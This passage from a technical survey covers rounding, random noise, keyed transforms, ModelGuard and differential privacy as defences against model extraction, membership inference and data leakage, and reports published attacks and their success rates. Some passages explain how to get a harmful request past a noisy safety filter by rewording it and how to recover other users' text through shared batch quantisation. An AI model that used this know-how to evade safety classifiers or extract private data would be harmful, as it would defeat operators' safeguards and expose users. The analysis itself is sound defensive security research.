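Rounding hides small changes in output but not large ones. Suppose the true slope is 0.3037 and the service rounds to the nearest 0.01. If an attacker compares two inputs 0.002 apart, the true change is about 0.0006, but the rounded outputs differ by either 0 or 0.01, which gives an estimated slope of 0 or 5. If the inputs are 2 apart, the true change is 0.6074 and the rounded outputs differ by 0.60 or 0.61, which gives an estimated slope of 0.300 or 0.305.

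The new attack uses this idea. To find the slope at x in a direction d, the attacker queries a point at distance R on each side:

slope ≈ (f_r(x + Rd) − f_r(x − Rd)) / 2R

Here f_r is the rounded output. Each rounded value is off by at most s/2, so the difference between two of them is off by at most s, and the slope is off by at most s/(2R). Doubling the window halves the largest possible error in the slope.

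The window must not contain a switching point, because the formula would then mix two slopes. The attacker therefore starts with a small window and repeatedly quadruples its width until the outputs at its ends are at least 64 steps apart, which limits the error to about 1.6%. At each width, the attacker also checks that the output in the middle is close to the average of the outputs at the ends. If no window meets both conditions, the attacker accepts a difference as small as four steps or abandons the point.

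The table shows how many networks the new attack extracted.

| Bits (N) | Rounding step | Average relative change in outputs | 20 inputs, 10 hidden units | 40 inputs, 20 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | not reported | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | not reported | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
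| 8 | 0.0078 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.125 | a few per cent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Noman and colleagues used a loose standard for extraction, counting a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the original's output. The best copies at N = 32 did much better, with errors of around 0.01%, but errors approached 10% by N = 20. Coarser rounding therefore made the copies less accurate well before it stopped the attack.

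Rounding also increased the number of queries the attack needed. The researchers tried one larger network, with 80 inputs, 40 hidden units and about 3,300 parameters. Copying it took 7.7 million queries at N = 32 and 12.2 million at N = 18, where the copy's error was 35%. At N = 16 the attack used 31.5 million queries and still failed, with an error of 68%. Even the run at N = 32 took over 2,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the 2020 attack on its unrounded network.

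### Which setting is safe?

Noman and colleagues conclude that N = 16 is the safe setting, where rounding changes the outputs users receive by about five parts per million. Their results don't fully support this. One of the three networks with 40 inputs was extracted at N = 16, by their definition. In a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers of 15 units each, the attack copied the network with an error of 12% at N = 16 and 11% at N = 8, although they describe N = 8 as a setting at which neither attack succeeds. The attack failed only at N = 4, where rounding changes the outputs by a few per cent.

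The two-layer result comes from a single network, so it can't show that deeper networks are easier to copy. But it rules out N = 16, or even N = 8, as safe for every network. The error was also 12% at N = 32, which suggests that something other than rounding was limiting the copy.

The researchers attribute the failures at N = 16 to the windows, which had to be wide enough to span many rounding steps but narrow enough to avoid switching points. I doubt this is the whole explanation. At N = 16, 64 rounding steps amount to an output change of only 0.002, while the reported errors imply that a typical output was between 1 and 2. With ten hidden units, a window that small should often fit between switching points. The failures may therefore be due as much to this version of the attack as to any limit on what an attacker can learn from 16-bit outputs.

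The study assumes that the attacker knows the rounding step, so it did not test whether hiding the step helps. But the slope formula uses only the two released values and the distance between the inputs. The attacker needs the step only to choose a window and to decide how much deviation from a straight line to accept, and can work out the step from a few outputs. Hiding it would add very few queries to an attack that already takes millions.

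These tiny networks were trained briefly on random data and returned one raw number instead of a set of probabilities. The step sizes in the table therefore don't translate directly into decimal places for a commercial classifier.

### Rounding the output of a language-model block

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, tried a related attack on parts of real language models. Many such models contain blocks in which each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a curved function and multiplies the result by the other. The output has no sharp bends, so the attacker instead measures its curvature, which, like slope, requires comparing the outputs for neighbouring inputs.

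One experiment isolated the effect of output rounding by running the first block of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding only the numbers it returned. The researchers restricted the attack to 192 of the block's 1,024 inputs and 128 of its outputs. To compensate for the rounding, they changed the inputs by much larger amounts between queries.

| Format of the returned numbers | Distance moved between queries | Median error of the copy |
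|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.003 | 0.08% |
| 32-bit | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 and 10, combined | 1.9% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 5 | 8.0% |

BF16 keeps only about eight significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits. The attack worked in that format only after the researchers relaxed its standard for accepting a unit's weights. It then found candidates for 2,975 of the 3,072 units. As with the small ReLU networks, the copy got gradually worse as the outputs got coarser.

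Nobody can yet use this method on a commercial service, because it needs direct access to a block's inputs and outputs. Shi and Fu write that working these out from a model's final answers is still an unsolved problem. The basic attack also takes nearly ten million queries to the block, and the attacker must know the block's dimensions and output format in advance. Shi and Fu recommend that operators who offer such access return less precise numbers where users can tolerate them, but note that rounding did not prevent working copies in their tests.

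### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means using a model's outputs to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict how cancer patients will respond to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had cancer.

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The simplest attack on the scores is therefore to submit a record and guess that it was in the training data if the model is very confident. Several proposed defences alter the scores to hide this difference without changing the top label. MemGuard does this by making carefully chosen changes to the scores, and rounding is a cruder way to do it.

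An attacker can get some way with the label alone, by guessing that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. When half the candidate records are members, this guess is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

Suppose an attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right about all of its training records but only 60% of new ones, the guess is right 70% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

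*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes a considerably better attack. It estimates a record's distance from the model's decision boundary by measuring how much the record can be changed before its label changes. Records used in training tend to lie further from the boundary. For a two-class logistic regression, the distance is exactly |ln(p/(1 − p))| divided by the length of the weight vector, so measuring it gives the same information as the hidden score p. The researchers expected this relationship to hold approximately for neural networks.

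They measured the distance for images with HopSkipJump, the same label-only search that Sitawarin and colleagues used against hidden preprocessing. For other kinds of data, they made many random changes to each record and counted how often the label stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses when half the records were members, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Correct label only | Attack on scores | Attack on scores, with MemGuard | Random changes, with or without MemGuard |
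|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays (Texas) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping (Purchase) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Places visited (Location) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the attack that used the model's scores to chance but had no effect on the attack that used only its labels. On the Texas data, an attacker who relied on the altered scores did much worse than one who simply guessed that a record was in the training data if the model labelled it correctly. The original tests of MemGuard had used attacks developed on models without it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore suggest using the simple guess as a check. If an attack on a defended model does much worse than that guess, the attack has not adapted to the defence.

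They did not test rounding, though they expected it to fail in the same way. No experiment is needed for rounding that leaves the top label unchanged, because an attacker who uses only labels gets the same answers with or without rounding, whether or not the rounding rule is secret.

Releasing only labels does increase the number of queries an attacker needs for each guess. With scores, the attacker needs only one query per record. In tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, matching that attack took about 2,500 label-only queries per record. Combining the distance measurement with shifted copies of the picture gave the best results but took about 12,500 queries. With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks still beat the simple guess by four percentage points.

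At the prices the researchers quote, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents, a trivial sum for an attacker interested in one person. Checking a list of 10,000 people would take 25 million queries and cost about $2,500, and the operator would be more likely to notice that many queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would help much, because an attacker can open several accounts.

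The tests favoured the attacker. Most of the models had small training sets and overfitted them, meaning they did much better on their training records than on new ones. The attackers also knew the kind of model and had similar data to practise on. Every attack revealed little about the training records of the model for the Adult data, which overfitted much less. This suggests changing how models are trained rather than what they output. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, reduced all the attacks, as did a strong penalty on large weights. Both lowered the model's accuracy, but starting from a model trained on public data recovered much of the loss.

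### Rounding to one digit

Liew and Takahashi (2020), in *FaceLeaks*, rounded scores much more heavily and found no benefit. They studied face-recognition services built on a general "teacher" model, which they had trained on photographs of 8,631 people. The attacker could query only the services and wanted to know whether the teacher had been trained on a particular person's photographs.

Single photographs revealed little, so the researchers pooled the outputs for several photographs of each person. They measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is random guessing. The attack scored 0.70 against a service that returned the teacher's internal description of a face, 0.68 against one that returned the similarity of two faces, and 0.62 against one that returned scores for 20 known people. Rounding every number to one significant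 figure left all three results unchanged, probably because the errors average out over many photographs.

None of these attacks is strong, and 0.62 would be poor evidence about any one person. When the third service returned only the highest of its 20 scores, success fell to 0.50, so this was more effective than rounding every score to one digit. Adding enough random noise reduced success to 0.49 but made the scores less reliable, and the same amount of noise had almost no effect on the other two services.

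The figures for rounding concern membership inference. Liew and Takahashi also tried attribute inference, in which the attacker deduces a private characteristic of the person in a photograph. Two similarity scores were enough to guess gender better than chance. Guessing such a broad characteristic probably doesn't require precise scores, so rounding may not prevent it, but this is a guess because they didn't measure the effect of rounding on attribute inference.

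### Rounding inside the model

Operators also quantise a model's weights and activations (its intermediate results) to save memory and computing time. This differs from rounding the output, and it gives no comparable guarantee of privacy.

As with the MNIST scores, rounding an output can never give an attacker more information. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) states this as I(X; Q(V)) ≤ I(X; V), where X is the private input, V is the exact output, Q is a fixed rounding rule and I measures shared information. The inequality does not apply to quantising the weights or activations, because this produces a slightly different model whose outputs can't necessarily be calculated from the original's. Those outputs might reveal more or less than the original's.

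In the MIT study, for example, the 2020 attack worked almost perfectly when Noman and colleagues rounded the weights to 16 bits and left the outputs alone. The network still produced straight lines with sharp bends, and the attacker could measure their slightly changed slopes exactly. Rounding the outputs to 16 bits had stopped the same attack completely.

Liu and Zhu studied model inversion, in which an attacker tries to generate a recognisable picture of a person in the training data. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the target model and a separate model recognised the intended person. The results were uneven for a palmprint classifier covering 50 people.

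| Precision of weights and activations | Classifier's accuracy | Success of a label-only attack | Success of an attack on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99% | 20% | 54% |
| 8 bits | 98% | 30% | 40% |
| 6 bits | 98% | 18% | 28% |
| 4 bits | 60% | 20% | 32% |

Going from 32 bits to 8 hindered the attack on scores but raised the label-only attack's success rate from 20% to 30%. That increase is only five people, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that lower precision reliably protects against the label-only attack. On an iris classifier, four-bit precision reduced the success of the attack on scores from 91% to 34%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 21%, too low to be useful.

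Choosing the precision carefully can give better protection. Liu and Zhu designed a method that gives different layers different numbers of bits and tunes the rounding to preserve accuracy without making people easier to tell apart. At an average of about four bits, it reduced the success of the score-based attack on palmprints from 54% to 26%, while accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. They designed the method to protect privacy, which is not usually the aim of an operator who quantises a model to save money.

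They left out attacks that need the model's gradients, because quantisation prevented the gradients from being calculated. Athalye and colleagues had found that image classifiers with blocked gradients were often still vulnerable, so the failure of a gradient-based attack would have been weak evidence of privacy.

### A numerical setting that leaks other people's data

Quantisation can create a leak that the original model did not have. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) call this "Quantamination" in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*. To save time, services often process requests from several users together in a batch. Some also choose the rounding step for the activations while the model is running, from the largest and smallest values present. If the software calculates one step for the whole batch, one user's request affects the rounding of everyone else's.

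In eight-bit quantisation, the step between adjacent values is the range of values divided by 255. Suppose an attacker's activations run from −1 to 1. If the attacker's request is processed alone, the step is 2/255, or about 0.008, and an activation of 0.3 is rounded to 0.298. If another user's request in the same batch produces an activation of 4, the range grows to 5, the step grows to about 0.020, and the attacker's 0.3 is rounded to 0.294. The attacker can't see these internal values, but the change in rounding slightly alters the probabilities in the attacker's own answer.

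To read the other user's text, the attacker records the log-probability of the top token in their own answer. They then rerun their request alongside one candidate token after another until the log-probability matches the recorded value to within a millionth. They can do this on their own computer if the model is open. They try likely continuations first, so each token they recover makes the next one easier to guess.

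Foerster and colleagues tested this on three small language models of one million to 135 million parameters, with two users in each batch. They recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. The attack needed an average of 424 to 1,343 guesses per token on text similar to a model's training data or with the two general-purpose models, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing. It was much slower on unfamiliar text, where most runs of the smallest model did not finish.

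The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on a commercial service, where it would be harder. When they sent one prompt to a hosted model 20 times at temperature zero, the log-probabilities varied between runs, which could hide such small differences. Rounding the released log-probabilities would probably also hide many of these differences, though they did not test this. An attacker could still look for requests whose log-probabilities fall close to a rounding boundary.

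Calculating a separate step for each token is the more direct remedy, and it removes the leak completely. Many programs for serving language models already do this because it is also more accurate and can be faster. But when Foerster and colleagues surveyed the software, a shared step was still the default in one eight-bit mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and in the general-purpose tools ONNX Runtime and PyTorch.

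## Secret keys and random noise in place of a secret rule

A randomly chosen key is a better secret than a rounding step. It can be both easy to replace and impossible to learn through queries, which are the conditions Carlini and colleagues set for a secret. In most published tests, though, attackers still got much of what they wanted without finding the key.

The moderation service that gives a photograph a score of 0.8372 could add the same secret random number to every score, add new noise each time it answers, round scores up or down at random, or use a secret key to choose noise that stays the same for each photograph.

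### Fixed offsets, fresh noise and random rounding

Adding a fixed secret number to every score protects very little. An attacker with a good copy of the model can easily find the number, as with Carlini and colleagues' fixed vector. Even without a copy, an attacker can subtract one released score from another to get the true difference.

Fresh noise leaves no lasting secret to find, because the service uses each random draw once and can publish the distribution. But an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of n independent draws has standard deviation σ/√n. A standard deviation of 0.05 therefore falls to 0.005 after 100 repeats and to 0.0005 after 10,000. *ADS-C* (2026), a proposal for protecting classifiers from copying, claims that repetition can undo any defence that draws new randomness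 for each query.

Stochastic rounding has the same weakness. The service rounds to a multiple of the step s, but chooses between the two nearest multiples at random, favouring the closer one. If the exact score is a fraction f of the way from the lower multiple to the upper one, the service rounds up with probability f. The average answer is then exactly the hidden score. The variance of one answer is s²f(1 − f), which is at most s²/4, so the standard error after n repeats is at most

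s / (2√n)

With 100 repeats, the standard error is at most s/20. For the photograph and a step of 0.05, the two nearest multiples are 0.80 and 0.85, and f is 0.744, so the service returns 0.85 about 74% of the time. After 100 queries, the average is typically within about 0.002 of 0.8372.

Ordinary rounding would return 0.85 every time, so random rounding reveals more than a published, predictable rule with the same step. Plaud and colleagues deliberately used the same effect with their random thresholds.

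### Noise that repeats

To stop an attacker from averaging the noise away, the service can make it repeatable. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns a value that looks random to anyone without the key, but is always the same for that key and input. If the service computes its noise this way, sending the photograph 100 times produces 100 identical answers. Averaging them doesn't reduce the noise, because the √n in the formula applies to independent draws and all 100 answers use the same draw.

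A key of this kind does well on both tests. The operator can generate another instantly, and a good pseudorandom function does not reveal its key through its outputs. However, frequent key changes weaken the protection because each new key gives every photograph a new draw of noise. Someone who sends the same photograph under 100 successive keys can average the answers to reduce the noise.

Repeatable noise also makes the errors it causes permanent, so a customer can't get a better answer by submitting the same input again. *ADS-C* accepts this as preferable to inconsistent answers, and limits the harm by concentrating the errors on inputs where the model already had low confidence.

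The more serious problem is that an attacker can change the input slightly. Altering one pixel usually leaves the exact score almost unchanged but produces entirely new noise. Averaging the scores of 100 near-copies therefore reduces the noise to about a tenth of its original size, though the changes themselves add a small error.

An attacker trying to get past a filter may not need to average out the noise. Suppose a filter blocks at 0.70 and adds keyed noise spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. A harmful request that scores 0.72 passes if its noise is below −0.02, which has a 30% chance. Resending the same words gives the same noise, but each rewording that scores about the same gets a new draw, so the attacker needs three or four attempts on average.

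### What related queries revealed in practice

Facebook made its noise depend on the contents of an advertiser's list, and researchers bypassed it by adding fake phone numbers. Two systems for answering questions about private databases used more careful versions of this method and had similar problems.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics offers TableBuilder, an online tool that counts people in census data. According to *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (2023), the tool does not limit repeat requests for a table, so the bureau designed its noise to be the same each time. Two queries that match the same people get the same noise, even if they are worded differently.

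Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got round this with queries about different groups that add up to the same total. For instance, a suburb's population equals its residents under 40 plus the rest, and also its residents under 50 plus the rest. Each group has its own noise, so each sum is a separate noisy estimate of the same number, and the attacker can average these estimates.

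They tested this on made-up data, using a programming interface to the bureau's algorithm. When the noise was at most 2 in either direction, 400 queries per value were enough to recover exact counts for a column with more than 107 values, including small counts that the system had replaced with zero. They also showed that hiding the noise range would not help much. An attacker could find a range of 5 with over 95% probability using 200 queries, and any range up to 10 with about 90% probability using 1,000.

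Diffix, a commercial system, mixed a secret value into its noise. Part of the noise depended on the conditions in a query and part on exactly which people matched them. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) found that this second part revealed private facts.

Suppose an attacker knows enough about Bob to single him out and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker sends two queries about people without HIV, worded so that the matching groups can differ only by Bob. If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical and much of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If he doesn't, the groups differ, so less noise cancels and the answers tend to be further apart. A few variations on the pair are enough to tell whether Bob has HIV.

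A second attack on the same weakness inferred private attributes for at least 93% of people in four real datasets. It was right 93.3% to 97.1% of the time and used a median of 304 queries per person. A version that used at most 32 queries was 91.7% accurate but worked on only 55.4% of people. Neither attack recovered Diffix's secret value.

### Keyed noise on a language model's logits

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, applied keyed noise to the attack that finds a language model's hidden size from its logits. Their defence has four steps:

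1. The model processes the prompt and produces its hidden state, the list of numbers just before the logits, and then the logits.
2. A pseudorandom function with a secret key turns the hidden state into a seed.
3. The seed determines a noise value for each token, drawn from a distribution that the operator can publish.
4. The service adds the noise to the logits before using or releasing them.

The noise has to vary between prompts because a fixed offset barely affects the attack. Let L be a table with one row of logits per prompt, and let b be the offset. The released table is L + 1bᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Every row of 1bᵀ is the same, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is one. Adding it changes the rank of L by at most one. For a hidden size of 4,096, the attacker would measure 4,095, 4,096 or 4,097. Boyle and colleagues' statement that the rank stays the same is slightly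 too strong, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. The attacker can also remove the offset by subtracting one row from all the others.

The seed is not based on the last few tokens, as it is in some methods for watermarking AI text, because that would create the same problem. An attacker could end every prompt with the same words and get the same noise each time.

They tested the defence on Mistral-7B, a small open model with a hidden size of 4,096, using 10,000 prompts. Noise gives a table of logits full rank, so the attacker looks at its singular values, which measure how strongly the logits vary in each independent direction. Without noise, the sorted values drop sharply after number 4,096. The drop was still clear when the researchers added 0.1 to the logits of a random half of the tokens. Adding 0.5 left a visible bend, and adding 1 or 2 left no recognisable drop.

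Averaging repeated queries recovered the pattern when the noise was independent. When the noise added 2 to half the tokens, the defence failed at about 40 repeats. Averaging that many repeats reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to about 0.16. This is consistent with the single-query results, where a bend was still visible with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a clear drop remained at 0.05.

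Keyed noise still hid the size after the researchers averaged 50 tables, the most they tried. However, they used new random prompts for each table, because repeating a prompt would only have repeated its keyed noise. This makes the result hard to compare with the test of independent noise, where the underlying logits were the same every time. Averaging unrelated prompts weakens the pattern in the logits as well as the noise, which Boyle and colleagues suggest may explain the different results. Near-copies of the same prompts would have been a harder test, since they could keep the logits similar while changing the noise.

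### Keeping the model useful

Adding noise to the logits can change which tokens are most likely, which makes the model worse. Boyle and colleagues tried to avoid this by sorting the noise to match the order of the logits, so that the most likely token got the largest noise value. But the sorted noise revealed the hidden size even without the logits. Multiplying the logits by random amounts damaged the text and also failed to stop the attack.

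They had more success by first passing the logits through a function called softplus:

softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

Softplus leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero, without changing the order of the values. It gives no protection alone because an attacker can invert it. Before applying softplus, the researchers multiplied the logits by a random number between 1 and 4, which widens the gaps between the most likely tokens. They added keyed noise afterwards.

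The table shows the effect on Mistral-7B. MMLU is the collection of exam questions, and lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to a larger model.

| Change to the logits | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Agreement on the top 50 tokens | Withstood the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | 100% | No |
| Normally distributed noise on half the tokens | 53.65% | 3.74 | 76% | Yes |
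| 3 added to a tenth of the tokens | 44.75% | 6.43 | 51% | Yes |
| Softplus, then 1 added to a quarter of the tokens | 56.67% | 3.35 | 92% | No |
| Softplus, then normally distributed noise on a quarter | 56.55% | 3.37 | 94% | Yes |

The last design lowered the model's MMLU score by about one percentage point, but on average it moved half of the probability to other tokens (a total variation distance of 0.50 from the original probabilities). The perplexity test could hardly detect this because it generated text at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always selects the most likely token. Customers who use the probabilities to judge the model's confidence would notice the change.

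The attacks included the original search for a drop in the singular values, averaging, and robust PCA, which separates a simple pattern from a few large errors. The researchers also designed two attacks that undo the softplus step. One of these estimated the hidden size at about 3,600 when the noise was a constant added to some of the tokens. None of the attacks worked against softplus followed by normally distributed noise. This is encouraging evidence, but nobody has proved that unpredictable noise of this size hides the model's dimensions. The security of the pseudorandom function only makes the noise unpredictable. Boyle and colleagues leave the search for better attacks to later work.

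### Transforming inputs with a key

A key can also change the input. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed rearranging a picture's pixels in an order set by a secret key and training the classifier on the rearranged pictures. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they kept only the key secret. An attacker without the key can't calculate which changes to the original picture would fool the classifier.

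Taran and colleagues warn that anyone who sees the rearranged picture can easily discover the key. Their pictures had 784 pixels, which allows about 10¹⁹³⁰ orders, yet two specially made pictures would reveal the one in use. With 256 shades of grey, an attacker can give each of the 784 positions its own pair of shades across the two pictures, then see where each pair ends up. The operator therefore has to keep the defence's intermediate results hidden. Taran and colleagues also assume that every device has its own key, and so its own separately trained classifier.

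Rearranging the whole picture works for simple images but destroys too much information in photographs. A classifier using it reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95% for an ordinary one. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) therefore divides each picture into small blocks and makes the same keyed change within every block. It tests shuffling the pixel values, inverting half of them, and encrypting half of them.

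With blocks of four by four pixels, the encrypted version was 92.30% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.48% accurate under a standard gradient attack. A classifier with adversarial training was 46.44% accurate under the same attack. But AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that attackers never see the model's output under the correct key. Even their query-based attacks used a key the attacker had guessed. A public service applies the correct key to everyone's pictures, so any customer can see that output.

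### Later evaluations of keyed transforms

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured how much that assumption mattered. Their keyed classifier was 97.69% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 93.78% accurate under a gradient attack made without the key. Accuracy fell to 0.43% under Square Attack, in which the attacker sends altered pictures and watches the scores, because the service transformed those pictures with the right key.

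To resist this, Iijima and colleagues trained four models with different keys and averaged the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. Accuracy under Square Attack rose to 76.50%. They tested the defence with a standard collection of attacks that nobody had adapted to it. Only five combinations of models are possible, so an attacker who repeats each query could probably average out much of the randomness.

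Even an attacker who can't send queries may not need the key. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who has stolen the classifier's weights and has its training data. They kept the classifier unchanged and used the known labels to train a new network that turned images into inputs it could classify correctly. This network replaced the secret transform and let gradients pass through. Adversarial images made this way reduced the accuracy of a classifier with block-wise pixel shuffling from 96.98% to 0%.

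Rusu and colleagues also designed a more complicated transform with a 64-bit key. It represents each picture by the internal values of a small neural network trained to reproduce it, and the key sets the random starting point. The best of the 100,000 wrong keys they tried gave 57% accuracy, compared with over 93% for the right one. The attack that had broken pixel shuffling reduced this classifier's accuracy to 35%, and they do not claim it is robust. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), which proposes another keyed defence, also accepts that carefully designed attacks can bypass the earlier one.

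Attackers can also recover some keyed transforms from a system's answers to their queries. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes an attack that recovered the secret transform inside a detector for watermarked images. The number of queries grew roughly with the square of the transform's dimension. The same attack revealed nothing useful about the paper's own design, so whether the transform leaks depends on how the system uses the key.

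### Keys that separate one device from another

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) had the more limited aim of stopping pictures that fool one device from fooling others. If a manufacturer puts the same classifier in home cameras and bank cameras, a burglar can buy a home camera, find pictures that fool it, and use them at the bank. Sitatapatra gives each classifier a key that changes its training. Part of the key is a rule about which internal values normal pictures may produce, and the camera raises an alarm if a picture breaks the rule.

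The alarm helped more than making the classifiers different did. In one test, strong adversarial pictures made on one classifier reduced another's accuracy to 15% without keys and 21% with different keys, but the keyed classifier's alarm flagged 95.5% of them. A subtler attack reduced accuracy from about 94% to 61%, and the alarm flagged only 0.3% of the pictures.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that someone with access to a keyed camera can still find pictures that fool it by observing its outputs. The key is only meant to stop those pictures from fooling other cameras. Using a key added between 0.6% and 7.5% to the computing needed for each picture, but replacing it means training a new classifier. The researchers therefore suggest a separate key for each bank and a few dozen keys for a mass-market product. Similar keys offered less protection because attacks could transfer between them.

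This arrangement does little for the operator of a single online service, because every attacker can query the same classifier they want to fool, under the same key.

### ModelGuard

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is designed to protect classifiers from copying without depending on a secret. It assumes that attackers know the method, can reproduce it and can send any number of queries. It doesn't use random noise because such attackers could average the noise away.

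ModelGuard has two versions, and both keep the top label and limit how far the other scores can move. ModelGuard-W changes the scores in the way that would most mislead someone who assumes they are unaltered. ModelGuard-S groups similar sets of scores and returns the same set for the whole group. It keeps a list of previously returned sets for each top label and returns the first one close enough to the new scores. If none is close enough, it returns the exact scores and adds them to the list.

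Returning the first acceptable answer on the list keeps every response consistent. If the service returned the nearest answer instead, adding a new answer to the list could change its response to an old query and reveal that the old scores lay near the edge of a group. When Tang and colleagues repeated 50,000 queries under the nearest-answer rule, between 393 and 2,443 of the answers changed.

The table shows the accuracy of copies of a bird classifier that was itself 82.19% accurate. One of the strongest attacks calculated which original scores could have led to each released answer and averaged them.

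| Scores released | Copy made from scores at face value | Best copy from any attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Rounded to one decimal | 63.27% | 66.33% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 55.56% |
| Top label only | 49.10% | 53.33% |

ModelGuard-W did by far the best until the attacker took account of it, after which it did slightly worse than plain rounding. ModelGuard-S lost little protection, because knowing the method does not help an attacker distinguish scores that lead to the same answer. It is a better form of coarse output, and its protection does not depend on secrecy. It still did not prevent copying. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the best copy was 85.36% accurate with ModelGuard-S and 87.86% with exact scores.

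This protection makes the scores users receive less accurate. In these tests, the changes to a set of scores could add up to 1, so the top score could be wrong by as much as 0.5. At somewhat smaller distortions, the scores could still be used fairly well to recognise unfamiliar pictures. Tang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they could build only part of the table of possible scores that their strongest attack ideally needs.

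### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also has a public mechanism, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A randomised method M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less one person's record can affect the output. If an attacker initially thinks a person is equally likely to be in the data or not, seeing the output can make them at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure either way, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1. This holds even if the attacker knows the method, the value of ε and every other record.

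Repeated queries weaken the guarantee by a known amount. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10, which allows an attacker near certainty. To keep the total at 0.1, the service must use an ε of 0.001 for each answer, which makes the noise 100 times larger. Averaging 100 answers reduces the noise only tenfold, so the attacker is left with ten times the noise of a single answer at the original setting. For TableBuilder, Asghar and Kaafar recommend noise that grows with the number of queries, which they call the soundest of the measures they considered.

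Gadotti and colleagues note that operators often have to add a lot of noise and strictly limit the number of queries to provide this guarantee. Choosing ε is difficult, and programming errors can break a guarantee that holds in theory. The researchers suggest that systems without the guarantee can still be useful if operators add other safeguards and let outsiders audit the systems.

The guarantee also covers only individual records. It can limit what a classifier reveals about a patient in its training data, but it does not hide a filter's threshold or stop someone from finding a harmful request that the filter allows.

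### The designs compared

| Design | What the operator hides | Can the operator replace it? | What queries reveal | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | One number or list of numbers | Yes, instantly | The offset, given a copy of the model; true differences without one | Scores are always off by the same amount |
| Fresh noise | Each random draw | The service does so for every answer | The exact score, through repetition | Answers vary |
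| Stochastic rounding | Each random choice | The service does so for every answer | The exact score, through repetition | Answers vary by up to one step |
| Keyed output noise | A key | Yes, instantly, but each new key provides a new draw | Not the key; related inputs may reveal the score | The same errors every time; distorted probabilities |
| Keyed input transform | A key and the transformed input | Yes, by retraining the model | Often not the key, but inputs that fool the model | Some accuracy |
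| ModelGuard-S | No secret rule | Not needed | Which group the scores belong to | Distorted scores |
| Differential privacy | Each random draw | The service does so for every answer | At most what ε allows about any one record | Noise and a limit on queries |

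## What confidentiality adds to a safety classifier

An operator can replace a secret key with random values, but not most parts of a safety classifier, because those parts have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Keeping them confidential may still help, but how much depends on which part the operator hides.

### What an operator can hide

| Part of the filter | What it is | What ordinary use reveals |
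|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The trained model that scores requests or answers | Its decisions on whatever the user sends |
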